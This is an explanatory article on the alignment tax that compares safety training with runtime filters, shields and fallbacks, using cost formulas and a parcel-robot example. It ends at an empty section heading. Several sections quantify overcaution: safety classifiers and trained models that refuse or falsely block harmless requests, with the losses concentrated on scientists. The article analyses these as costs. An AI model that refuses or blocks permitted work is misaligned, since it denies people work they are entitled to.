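# The alignment tax of runtime safety enforcement compared with safety training

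## What is an alignment tax, and where can safety be enforced?

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that people give up to make an AI system safe, compared with the same system without the safety measure. Alignment means getting a system to do what people intend without causing harm, and some writers call the tax a "safety tax". Developers can train a system until its own outputs are safe, in which case the tax is weaker performance or refusals of harmless requests. Or they can check the system's actions while it runs and block, replace or override the unsafe ones, in which case the tax is interrupted work, false alarms and the expense of checking. Writers on the alignment tax have mostly had training in mind. Engineers who build safety filters for robots have worked on runtime enforcement, usually without using the word "tax", so the two sets of results are rarely measured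 on the same scale.

### The term and its history

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, used the term in his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. He distinguished two responses to the tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* summarises. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading developers to do so or by helping them coordinate so that groups can pay it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

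Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They ran the same tests with and without a long prompt in front of each request. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python exercises, it lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On Lambada, a language test, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size.

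A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained further on human ratings. Its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing some of the original training back in. They wanted the tax low because a high one gives people a reason to use the more capable, unaligned model.

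Test scores measure only part of an alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates performance taxes from development taxes, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters, and from time-to-deployment taxes, the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest version of InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike roughly guessed that the whole InstructGPT effort took 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and the first pass took about nine months. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds implementation complexity to these taxes, since developers are less likely to adopt a safety technique that fits badly into their existing training process.

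Papers that express the alignment tax as a single number usually subtract one score from another. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the tax is a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards, so an improvement gives a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, counts only drops in the reasoning score, so the tax is zero if that score holds steady or rises.

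Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objected that such subtraction measures a loss without explaining it, and proposed a geometric definition. A language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and a capability, say arithmetic, to another, with an angle α between them. Safety training can move the point by at most a distance B. The largest safety gain ΔS that is compatible with a capability change ΔC is then

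ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If the two directions are at right angles, developers can use all of B for safety without changing the capability. If the angle is wider, getting the full safety gain reduces the capability. If it is narrower, the same change improves both. Young summarizes this as a tax rate, which for a single capability equals cos²α. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate reaches its maximum of 1 both when safety and capability rise together and when one can rise only as the other falls. Young describes only the second case. The rate is better read as a measure of how strongly the two are linked. It also does not count useful work blocked by a filter that developers add without changing the model.

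### Can the tax be negative?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found the same difference between small and large models that Askell and colleagues had found using only a prompt. Small models had "severe" alignment taxes after training on human ratings. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them.

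*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a forum essay, built a strategy on findings like these. It argues that commercial pressure for more capable AI will persist, so the safety techniques most likely to spread are those that also make a system more useful. A technique with no alignment tax only removes an objection to adopting it, while one that adds capability appeals even to a company indifferent to safety. The essay's main example is training on human feedback, which the leading laboratories all adopted because customers preferred the result. A later post, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), made a similar case against policymakers and investors who equate safety with lost market share.

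Readers of the 2024 essay raised three good objections. One pointed out that usefulness and safety may come from separable parts of the same process, so the model would probably become even more capable if the human raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. That reader added that every refusal still makes the model less useful at the moment of use. The essay's defenders replied that training on feedback changes a model's behaviour far beyond its refusals. Another reader raised opportunity cost, arguing that the money a laboratory spends on alignment is still a tax if it knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. A third noted that even if alignment research made AI more useful on average, a safe version of a very powerful system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

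Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Training on human feedback is plainly a gain over a raw pretrained model, which only continues text. Compared with a model that received equal effort for helpfulness alone, the safety portion may well reduce performance. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to the second comparison. They trained two models with equal compute, and in one of them devoted 5 percent of the training to conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit, including 9 of 10 on health and mental health. So diverting that training took little away from performance, at least there, although scores on such health evaluations reflect safety as well as quality and don't cleanly measure capability.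 *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building where the shortest corridor passes an open stairwell. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms for such a problem. The agent is the program that steers the robot. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, such as its position, its speed and whether it has a parcel on board. An action is what the agent does next, such as sending a command to the wheels. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Reinforcement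 learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the total reward as high as possible.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and γ is 0.99. The trip through the stairwell corridor takes 80 steps, so the delivery is worth 4.5 points at the start. A detour on the far side of the building takes 120 steps, so the delivery is worth 3.0. If the developers train the robot to always take the detour, the alignment tax on that delivery is 1.5 points.

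Language models loosely fit the same framework. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or, for a software agent, a command to run. Developers first pretrain the network to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it (train it further) on a much smaller, more targeted set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward.

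A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. A safety classifier typically scores how likely each request or action is to be unsafe, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold set by the developers. Suppose office staff send the robot 1,000 written instructions a month, and 10 of them would lead it into danger. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier might stop 7 of the 10 along with 5 harmless instructions. The 3 dangerous instructions it lets through are misses, and the 5 harmless ones it stops are false blocks. With the threshold at 0.3, it might stop 9 of the 10, but also 60 harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

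### Where safety can be enforced

Developers can enforce safety earliest in training, through the data or the objective. For a robot, they can use constrained reinforcement learning. They define a cost alongside the reward, for instance 1 point whenever a wheel crosses a line half a metre from the stairs, and look for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit. A common method, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a robot that crosses the line once in every ten deliveries complies with a limit of 0.1 per delivery. For a language model, developers can similarly choose the text it learns from and the behaviour that fine-tuning rewards.

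Some safety limits, such as a maximum torque or a minimum distance from other cars, must hold at every step. These hard limits are difficult to learn, so engineers often enforce them with a safety filter, a component that passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. A shield is a filter that engineers derive from a formal model of the environment. Engineers can also use the filter during training. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and would fall down the stairs many times before it learned to avoid them, but the filter lets it explore the corridor without falling. This protection is less valuable in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

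Engineers can also add the filter only at deployment. The robot then learns its policy without the filter, so it may learn to cut the corner by the stairwell at full speed, and the filter would have to correct it on every trip.

If the robot takes its instructions through a language model, a guardrail classifier can screen the model's inputs, its outputs, or both. The classifier would block "take the stairs, it's quicker", but it might also block "leave the parcel by the stairs", which is harmless if the robot halts well short of the edge.

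Finally, a person can enforce safety. The robot stops at the landing, sends a camera image to an attendant and waits for approval. This costs wages and slows the robot, and a tired attendant can make the same two errors as a classifier, blocking safe actions and allowing unsafe ones.

Some safety measures can be moved between runtime and training. Askell and colleagues used a long prompt, a mild runtime measure that blocks nothing but takes up context space and compute with every request. They therefore also fine-tuned a model to answer as if the prompt were present, a method they called context distillation, so that most of the overhead came once, during training. Human testers preferred the prompted version about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduced quality.

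### What happens to a blocked action

A runtime check must also respond to any unsafe action it finds, and the choice of response affects the alignment tax as much as the check's accuracy does.

The simplest option is to reject the action and wait for another. This works well for a chatbot or a system that recommends drug doses, since either can pause briefly. It works poorly for a moving robot, which may keep rolling if it receives no command.

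A fallback is a prepared substitute that runs in place of the blocked action. For the robot, it would be an emergency stop. Stopping is safe, but the delay can reduce the points earned. If each stop and restart adds 60 steps to the 80-step trip, the delivery earns 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 by the detour.

In correction, the filter replaces the policy's action with the nearest safe action, which engineers call projection. Suppose the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared and is driving straight towards the edge, 32 centimetres away. It can stop in time from any speed up to 0.8 metres per second, so the filter reduces a command of 1.0 to 0.8 and leaves a command of 0.7 unchanged. At 8 centimetres the limit is 0.4. A filter is permissive if, like this one, it acts only when an action would actually make a failure possible or unavoidable. A cruder filter might forbid all movement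 within a metre of the stairs. If the permissive filter adds 10 steps to the trip, the delivery is still worth 4.0 points. However, it requires precise and correct values for the braking distance and the position of the edge.

For language, there is seldom a nearest safe answer to compute. Operators can instead reroute a flagged request to another model, usually a less capable or more restricted one. The instruction about leaving a parcel by the stairs would go to a simple planner that can use only approved routes, and the parcel would arrive by the detour. If the classifier had flagged a harmless message by mistake, the sender would lose 1.5 points for the slower delivery, whereas a flat rejection would have prevented the delivery altogether.

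## How can the two kinds of cost be compared fairly?

A robot that always takes the detour earns 1.5 points less per delivery than one that speeds past the stairwell. Part of that loss comes from the safety rule itself and would be the same under any method, because even a perfectly careful robot has to slow down near the edge. Only the rest of the loss is a fair basis for comparing training with filtering.

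### Unavoidable and excess cost

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) defines the best safe policy as the safe policy with the highest expected reward. A safe policy chooses only actions that lead to safe states. A state is safe if some policy could guarantee that the robot never enters a failure state from then on, such as lying at the foot of the stairs. A robot moving at 0.9 metres per second towards an edge 32 centimetres away has not fallen, but it can no longer stop in time, so its state is already unsafe.

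Let V be the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average, counting the effect of any filter attached to it. Then

unavoidable cost = V(best policy) − V(best safe policy)

excess cost = V(best safe policy) − V(policy that the method produces)

Suppose the robot's best safe policy keeps close to the far wall, slows a little and takes 84 steps instead of 80. It earns 4.3 points, so the unavoidable cost is 0.2. The detour earns 3.0, an excess cost of 1.3. The permissive filter earns 4.0, an excess cost of 0.3, because it has to correct a robot that learned to cut the corner. An emergency stop on every trip earns 2.4, an excess cost of 1.9.

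Experimenters seldom know the best policy, so their baseline is an ordinary trained system with shortcomings of its own. If that system falls short of the best policy by D, then

measured tax = unavoidable cost + excess cost − D

An unfiltered robot that wanders and takes 95 steps earns 3.8 points, 0.2 less than the filtered robot. The measured tax is therefore −0.2, even though slowing down near the stairs still lowers the filtered robot's score. In simulation, Oh and colleagues found that filtered agents matched or beat unfiltered ones. Filtered agents can score higher only if the unfiltered ones were not following the best policy.

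The excess cost can also be negative, which means the system is breaking the rule. Constrained reinforcement learning limits only the average safety cost, so a robot trained that way may take the corner too fast on a few trips and earn more reward than any safe policy could.

Nobody can compute the best safe policy for a language model, but the distinction between unavoidable and excess cost is still useful. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, a safe system can't give a useful answer, so the refusal is an unavoidable cost. On a harmless request, the best safe policy would answer as well as an unconstrained one, so any loss is excess. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) therefore measure what they call "safety cost" only on harmless requests.

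### What a benchmark difference leaves out

Most published definitions of the tax compare test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts the score after safety training from the score before, and *SAVeR²* does the same for reasoning but sets a minimum of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably sacrifice". This definition ties the tax to training and rules out a tax of zero before anyone has measured it.

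All three definitions depend on a change in the parameters, which a filter doesn't make, so its tax is zero however many harmless requests it blocks. For example, Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to a small group of approved users, while the public version, Claude Fable 5, launched with classifiers that pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The definitions give Fable 5 a tax of zero relative to Mythos 5, even though a chemist whose requests are repeatedly flagged loses the newer model's answers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* mentions that runtime guards add delay and complexity, but its definition of the tax counts neither.

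Evaluators can avoid this by scoring the whole system, with its filter and fallback. They then have to decide what a flagged task is worth. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testers of Fable 5 split over this. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, included the answers from Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another firm, published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The gap between the two scores measures how much the fallback rescues. The cost of the filter to someone with the fallback switched on is a different quantity:

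cost = share of tasks flagged × (unfiltered model's score on them − fallback's score on them)

Independent testers couldn't work this out, because they had no access to Mythos 5.

Before-and-after scores can mislead even when developers did retrain the model. Suppose developers train a model on reasoning and safety together, and its reasoning score rises from 60 to 63, but reasoning training alone would have raised it to 65. The *SAVeR²* definition gives a tax of zero, although adding safety made the final score 2 points lower than it would have been. The paper's derivation uses a better baseline, comparing each training step with the same step minus the safety component. Cutting the tax off at zero also distorts averages. If one model gains 2 points and another loses 2, the average tax comes out as 1 instead of 0.

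Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary test questions rarely set off a model's safety behaviour, so a difference in benchmark scores mostly reflects side effects such as forgotten knowledge. They instead used harmless requests that sound dangerous. A judge model compared the safety-trained model's answers with those of a copy whose refusal mechanism they had disabled, and they measured the loss from safety training as the share of comparisons that the copy won. On two of their three sets of requests, the models refused about equally often, and much of the loss came from the safety-trained model complying but giving less detailed or less accurate answers. This share is hard to interpret on its own, because two identical models would each win half the time if the judge never declared a tie. Differences in the share between groups of users are more informative.

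Test accuracy can even rise along with refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which tested the cultural knowledge of 26 models, measures the tax as extra refusals on sensitive questions. One 32-billion-parameter model had a tax of 25 percentage points. Yet the average accuracy score on the sensitive questions was about 0.48 for models without alignment training and 0.66 for fully trained ones, so a benchmark that scored only the answers given would have shown a gain.

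### Why most interventions can be false blocks

Harmful requests are usually so rare that even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 percent of them and falsely blocks 0.05 percent of the rest:

- harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- harmless requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500
- total interventions: about 595
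- share of interventions that are correct: 95 ÷ 595 ≈ 16 percent

This filter is 1,900 times as likely to block a harmful request as a harmless one, which sounds like more than enough. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, explains why it isn't. If a fraction π of cases are truly positive and a fraction p of the flags should be correct, then

required ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − π) ÷ π)

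For half of the flags to be correct, the ratio must be at least 99 when 1 case in 100 is positive, and at least 9,999 when 1 in 10,000 is, as in the example. To reach that ratio, the filter would have to cut its false blocks from 1 in 2,000 harmless requests to about 1 in 10,500 while still catching 95 percent of the harmful ones. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, has an estimated ratio of only 4.3, but with a base rate of 17.3 percent, about 47 percent of its flags would be correct, nearly three times the filter's share.

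*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a defence screens 100,000 interactions and stops 90 percent of the attacks. The share of interventions that are correct varies more than tenfold with the base rate of attacks. The ROC AUC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, stays the same, so an operator can't work out from a published AUC how many customers the detector will wrongly stop. The paper recommends reporting results for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger share of the cases.

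A share of 16 percent may still be acceptable. The filter prevents 95 harmful answers but causes 500 false blocks, so, ignoring its other drawbacks, it is worth using if preventing one harmful answer outweighs about 5.3 false blocks. That threshold is easy to meet when the harmful answers would help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not when they only contain mildly rude language.

### Cost per request and the break-even point

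Safety training costs money once and may then make every later answer slightly worse. *Alignment Pretraining* added documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training text. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. The added documents were about 1 percent of the text, so a developer already planning the run would pay for roughly 200 of those hours, plus the cost of generating about 7.5 million documents. The lasting effect was a drop of at most 4 percentage points in average performance on seven capability tests.

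A guard model also costs something to build, though usually much less. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of *GuardReasoner* (2025), which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, took about 30 GPU-hours. Most of the cost of filtering comes later, with every request. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) gives a simple formula for a system that drafts documents and sends doubtful ones to staff:

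expected cost = c × (expected model calls) + m × (expected items handled by hand)

Here c is the price of a call and m the cost of handling an item. Extra calls save money if they spare staff enough work. For a filter on live requests, the formula also needs terms for delay and false blocks. The cost per request is then

k = c + wt + fB + vm

where c is now the computing for one check, t the delay and w the value of the user's time. A fraction f of all requests are false blocks, each costing B, and people review a fraction v at a cost of m each. Let G be the one-off cost of building the filter. Let T be the one-off cost of safety training, and ℓ the average value that each request loses because the trained model is weaker or refuses too much. The two routes cost the same after

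n = (T − G) ÷ (k − ℓ)

requests, provided that training costs more at the start and less per request.

The filter from the base-rate example can supply some of the numbers. *AgentDoG2* (2026) estimates computing costs by multiplying the tokens (pieces of text) that a guard reads and writes by public prices. If a guard has no public price, the paper uses the price of the model it was built from. At the paper's November 2026 rates for an 8-billion-parameter guard, a million checks would cost about $100 if each used 2,000 input tokens and 140 output tokens. The other figures are invented. The delay is 50 milliseconds per request, or about 14 hours per million requests, and users' time is worth $15 an hour. A false block costs $1, and a person reviews every intervention for $2. An answer is worth 10 cents, and safety training reduces that value by 0.8 percent.

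| | Filter | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Computing, per million requests | $100 | none |
| Delay, per million | $210 | none |
| False blocks, per million | $500 | in the line below |
| Weaker answers and over-refusals, per million | none | $800 |
| Human review, per million | $1,190 | none |
| Total per million requests | $2,000 | $800 |

Training has a one-off cost $54,000 higher than the filter's but saves $1,200 per million requests, so the two break even at 45 million requests. Below that number, the filter is cheaper.

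The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If nobody reviews the interventions, the filter costs $810 per million requests and the break-even point rises to 5.4 billion requests. If safety training reduces the value of answers by 2 percent instead of 0.8 percent, it costs as much per request as the filter and never recovers its higher initial cost. A small loss of capability is expensive because it affects every request, whereas the filter wrongly blocks only 1 in 2,000. Computing costs hardly affect the result, and they could be far lower. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a cost of $0.17 per million requests for its cheapest classifier.

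The comparison should use the number of requests the model will serve before its developer replaces it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. A model replaced that quickly would need to serve more than 500,000 requests a day to reach 45 million. The developer could reuse much of the training data for the successor, which would lower T the second time, but reusing a filter might take even less work.

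### Comparison at the same level of safety

The break-even figure is a fair comparison only if both routes let the same amount of harm through. The filter misses 5 of the 100 harmful requests. Suppose the trained model answers 20 of them, and each harmful answer does $1,000 of damage. The extra 15 answers cost $15,000 per million requests, more than twelve times what training saves. If people can't agree on a dollar value for harm, they can adjust the filter's threshold or the amount of safety training until both routes let through the same number of harmful requests, and then compare the costs.

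Without that adjustment, a safeguard that does nothing can look good because its cost is low. Yoon and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3, had a low safety cost in several languages other than English because its safety behaviour often didn't start in those languages. For most of the models they tested, safety improved about as much in Chinese as in English, but Chinese speakers lost more usefulness for nearly the same gain in safety.

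Matching at a single level of safety can also mislead, because the task success lost for each violation prevented changes as the rules get stricter. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested tool-using AI agents under five increasingly strict sets of rules. The three loosest sets prevented no violations, and agents completed 35.6 percent of their tasks under them. The fourth set prevented 59.7 percent of violations, with task success at 13.3 percent. The strictest prevented 68.1 percent, with success at 6.7 percent. Moving from the loose rules to the fourth set reduced task success by about 0.4 percentage points for each point of violations prevented, and moving from the fourth set to the strictest reduced it by about 0.8. The false block rate was 6.7 percent under both of the strictest sets, so it did not reflect the halving of task success between them.

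A curve also shows where the ranking of two methods reverses. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared safety classifiers that reason before they answer with versions that answer at once. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at thresholds that blocked 1 percent of harmless requests, one fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0 percent of unsafe requests without reasoning and 13.8 percent with it. Most operators would care more about that comparison than about overall accuracy, since even a 1 percent rate means 10,000 false blocks per million harmless requests.

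A single curve of safety against cost may not be enough for machines that move. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) compares filters for adaptive cruise control at eight settings, matching them by how much they intervene instead of by how safe they are. It plots safety separately against how much the filter intervenes, how jerky the drive is and how far the filter changes the car's commands. A filter that rarely intervenes but brakes hard could do well on the first plot and badly on the other two.

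### Who bears the cost

A filter can have a low overall rate of false blocks even if most of them fall on a few users. If the 500 false blocks in the example were spread evenly, someone who sends 100 requests a month would have one blocked about every 20 months. Suppose instead that 400 of them fall on ten biologists, who each send 100 of the million requests. The overall rate is still 0.05 percent, but each biologist has 40 of 100 requests wrongly blocked, while everyone else has about 1 in 10,000 wrongly blocked.

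Fable 5 had a similar pattern. Anthropic reported at launch that the fallback ran in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but it ran on most requests about biology and chemistry. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw it on about 8 percent of its test tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowers the index by about 1 point and the SRE Bench score from 22.90 to 10.69 percent.

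Changing a filter can have equally uneven effects. After Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5, Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, measured a drop of roughly 10 points on software engineering and almost none on professional services. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Most of the benefit went to people with everyday health and study questions, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still unusable for professional biology research.

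Safety training can also affect users unevenly. Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who write in languages other than English usually lose more usefulness, most clearly with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. Their evidence comes from copies of the models with the refusal mechanism disabled, which might differ from models that never had safety training. To check, they trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were English safety data. In this test, the loss was larger for English speakers, at 57.9 percent against an average of 41.6 percent for the other languages. The larger Qwen3 model had shown the same order when they used the disabled copy, so the check supports their method. But it doesn't reproduce the larger loss outside English, and the evidence for that still comes from the disabled copies of the other models.

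## Must overriding unsafe actions lower performance?

A filter lowers an agent's total reward only if the actions it substitutes lead, on average, to less reward than the actions it blocks. That often happens, but it doesn't have to. An agent trained with a sufficiently permissive filter can, in theory, do as well as the best safe policy, but one trained with an over-cautious filter may fall well short, however long it trains.

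### What an override costs

Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy with no filter. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions its policy might choose in that state. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies by means of advantages. Applied to an agent with and without a filter, and in the units that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses, it becomes

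V(filtered) − V(unfiltered) = average advantage of the executed actions ÷ (1 − γ)

The average covers the states the filtered agent visits. A visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier steps count more.

Since V(s) is itself an average over the agent's proposals, the average advantage in a state equals the average of Q(s, executed action) − Q(s, proposed action). When the filter passes a proposal, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero, so only overrides contribute. Let ρ be the intervention rate, weighted as above, and let L be the mean value lost per override, Q(s, proposed action) − Q(s, executed action). Then

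reward lost to the filter = ρ × L ÷ (1 − γ)

If the filter overrides 2 percent of actions, each override loses 0.5 points on average, and γ is 0.99, the total loss is 0.02 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 1.0 point. Dividing by 1 − γ is the same as multiplying by 100, the effective number of steps after later ones are discounted. Two of those 100 steps are overrides, which lose half a point each on average.

The parcel robot example provides a check on the formula. The permissive filter by the stairwell adds 10 steps to the robot's 80-step trip. If those steps come from ten overrides that each delay the robot by one step, each override reduces the delivery's value at the start of the trip by between 0.041 and 0.045 points. The total reduction is 0.43 points, which matches the difference between an 80-step delivery (4.48 points) and a 90-step one (4.05 points).

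The formula uses the intervention rate ρ in the states the agent reaches with the filter on. Engineers can easily measure it in the wrong states by running the agent without the filter and counting how often the filter would have stepped in. A robot that has just braked near the stairs goes on to situations that an unfiltered robot never meets, so this count misses them.

Overriding actions raises the reward if the replacements are better on average than the actions the agent proposed. Suppose one override in ten stops the robot from falling down the stairs and losing a delivery worth 8 points, while each of the other nine loses 0.5 points. The mean loss per override is (9 × 0.5 − 8) ÷ 10 = −0.35, so at the same 2 percent intervention rate, the filter raises the total reward by 0.7 points. A filter can't raise the reward of an agent that already follows the best possible policy, because no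 replacement action has a positive advantage.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) appears to show a case where overriding unsafe actions improved performance. Agents scored higher in a game when a shield checked their moves than when the same agents played without it. The paper also found that agents failed to learn the safety rules if they trained with a shield and got no feedback about blocked moves. Such agents propose many bad moves, so the shield has plenty of room to improve their play.

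### A bound that leaves out later rewards

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives a similar-looking bound for a filter that he tests on simulated cars. The designer gives the car a total safety budget for the trip. At each step, the filter divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and tightens the result if traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the estimated safety cost of the agent's action exceeds this threshold, the filter substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk. If the chance of an intervention is at most η at every step, then

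size of the change in total reward ≤ η × Δr ÷ (1 − γ)

This has the same form as the override formula, but Δr is the largest change in the reward for a single step, so it excludes an override's effect on later rewards. The proof assumes that the filtered and unfiltered runs earn different rewards only at steps where the filter intervenes. Real runs usually diverge after the first override, because a car that braked is in a different place from one that didn't.

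The parcel robot earns all 10 of its points at delivery, so slowing down by the stairs doesn't change its immediate reward. Δr and the bound are therefore both zero, even though the filter lowers performance by 0.43 points.

Replacing Δr with the largest change in Q, which includes future rewards, makes the bound valid without the assumption but much weaker. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 point and γ is 0.99, an override can change the immediate reward by at most 1 point but can change Q by up to 100. With η at 2 percent, the bound rises from 2 points to 200, which is more than the agent could earn in total. A low intervention rate therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of performance, because one override at the wrong moment can deprive an agent of nearly all its later reward.

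The filter reduced a trained driving agent's average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007 across four simulated tasks, which is strong evidence of a safety benefit, at least in simulation. But Tomashevskiy reports neither rewards nor intervention rates, so the experiments do not test the bound.

### Learning with a perfect filter

The override formula compares one agent with and without its filter. Oh and colleagues instead compare a filtered agent with the best safe policy, which shows whether filtering lowers performance more than safety requires.

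The failure set contains the states that must never occur. A function g(s) measures the safety margin and is negative in exactly those states. For the robot, g could be its distance from the edge of the stairs. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can still rule out failure. An action is safe if it has no chance of leading out of the safe set.

A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. It is the ideal case of a permissive filter.

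We can then treat the filter as part of the agent's environment. If the filter reduces a commanded speed of 1.0 metres per second to 0.8, then a command of 1.0 moves the robot at 0.8 and earns the resulting reward. The agent can learn in this environment with an ordinary algorithm, without any information about the filter.

Their theorem has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever it proposes.
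2. If a learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics, discounting and bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the highest possible reward in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the real one.

The first part holds at every step because the agent starts in the safe set and the filter only outputs actions that keep it there. The second part holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary problem that existing convergence proofs cover. The filtered agent must still meet the conditions of those proofs, such as enough exploration.

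The third part rests on a comparison of two equations. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter outputs when the agent proposes a. The highest value V(s) that an agent can reach from a state in the filtered environment satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [reward for φ(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

The value of the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [reward for a + γ × expected V(next state)]

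Under the first condition, the filter never outputs an unsafe action, and under the second, it lets every safe action through. Its possible outputs are therefore exactly the safe actions, so both equations take their maximum over the same set. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, and the two solutions must be equal. A policy also earns the same reward in the filtered environment as it does in the real one with the filter attached, so a shortfall of ε in training remains ε in use.

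The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. Once an agent has finished learning with the filter, an emergency stop is as good as a gentle correction, because the agent can propose the best safe action itself. The parcel robot that learned without a filter earned 2.4 points with emergency stops and 4.0 with corrections. If it trained with either filter for long enough, it could reach the 4.3 points of the best safe policy. It might still trigger overrides, because if the best speed is 0.8 and the filter turns 1.0 into 0.8, the robot earns as much by commanding 1.0 as by commanding 0.8.

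Under the theorem, only the excess performance loss disappears. The robot still loses an unavoidable 0.2 points by slowing down near the stairs. Oh and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", which is true only compared with the best safe policy.

The unavoidable performance loss can be large under a rule as strict as theirs. Suppose that, at any speed, a wheel has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping on the short corridor's polished floor and sending the robot over the edge. Every route through that corridor is then unsafe by definition. The best safe policy is the detour, worth 3.0 points, so the unavoidable loss is 1.5 points.

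### The test in Safety Gymnasium

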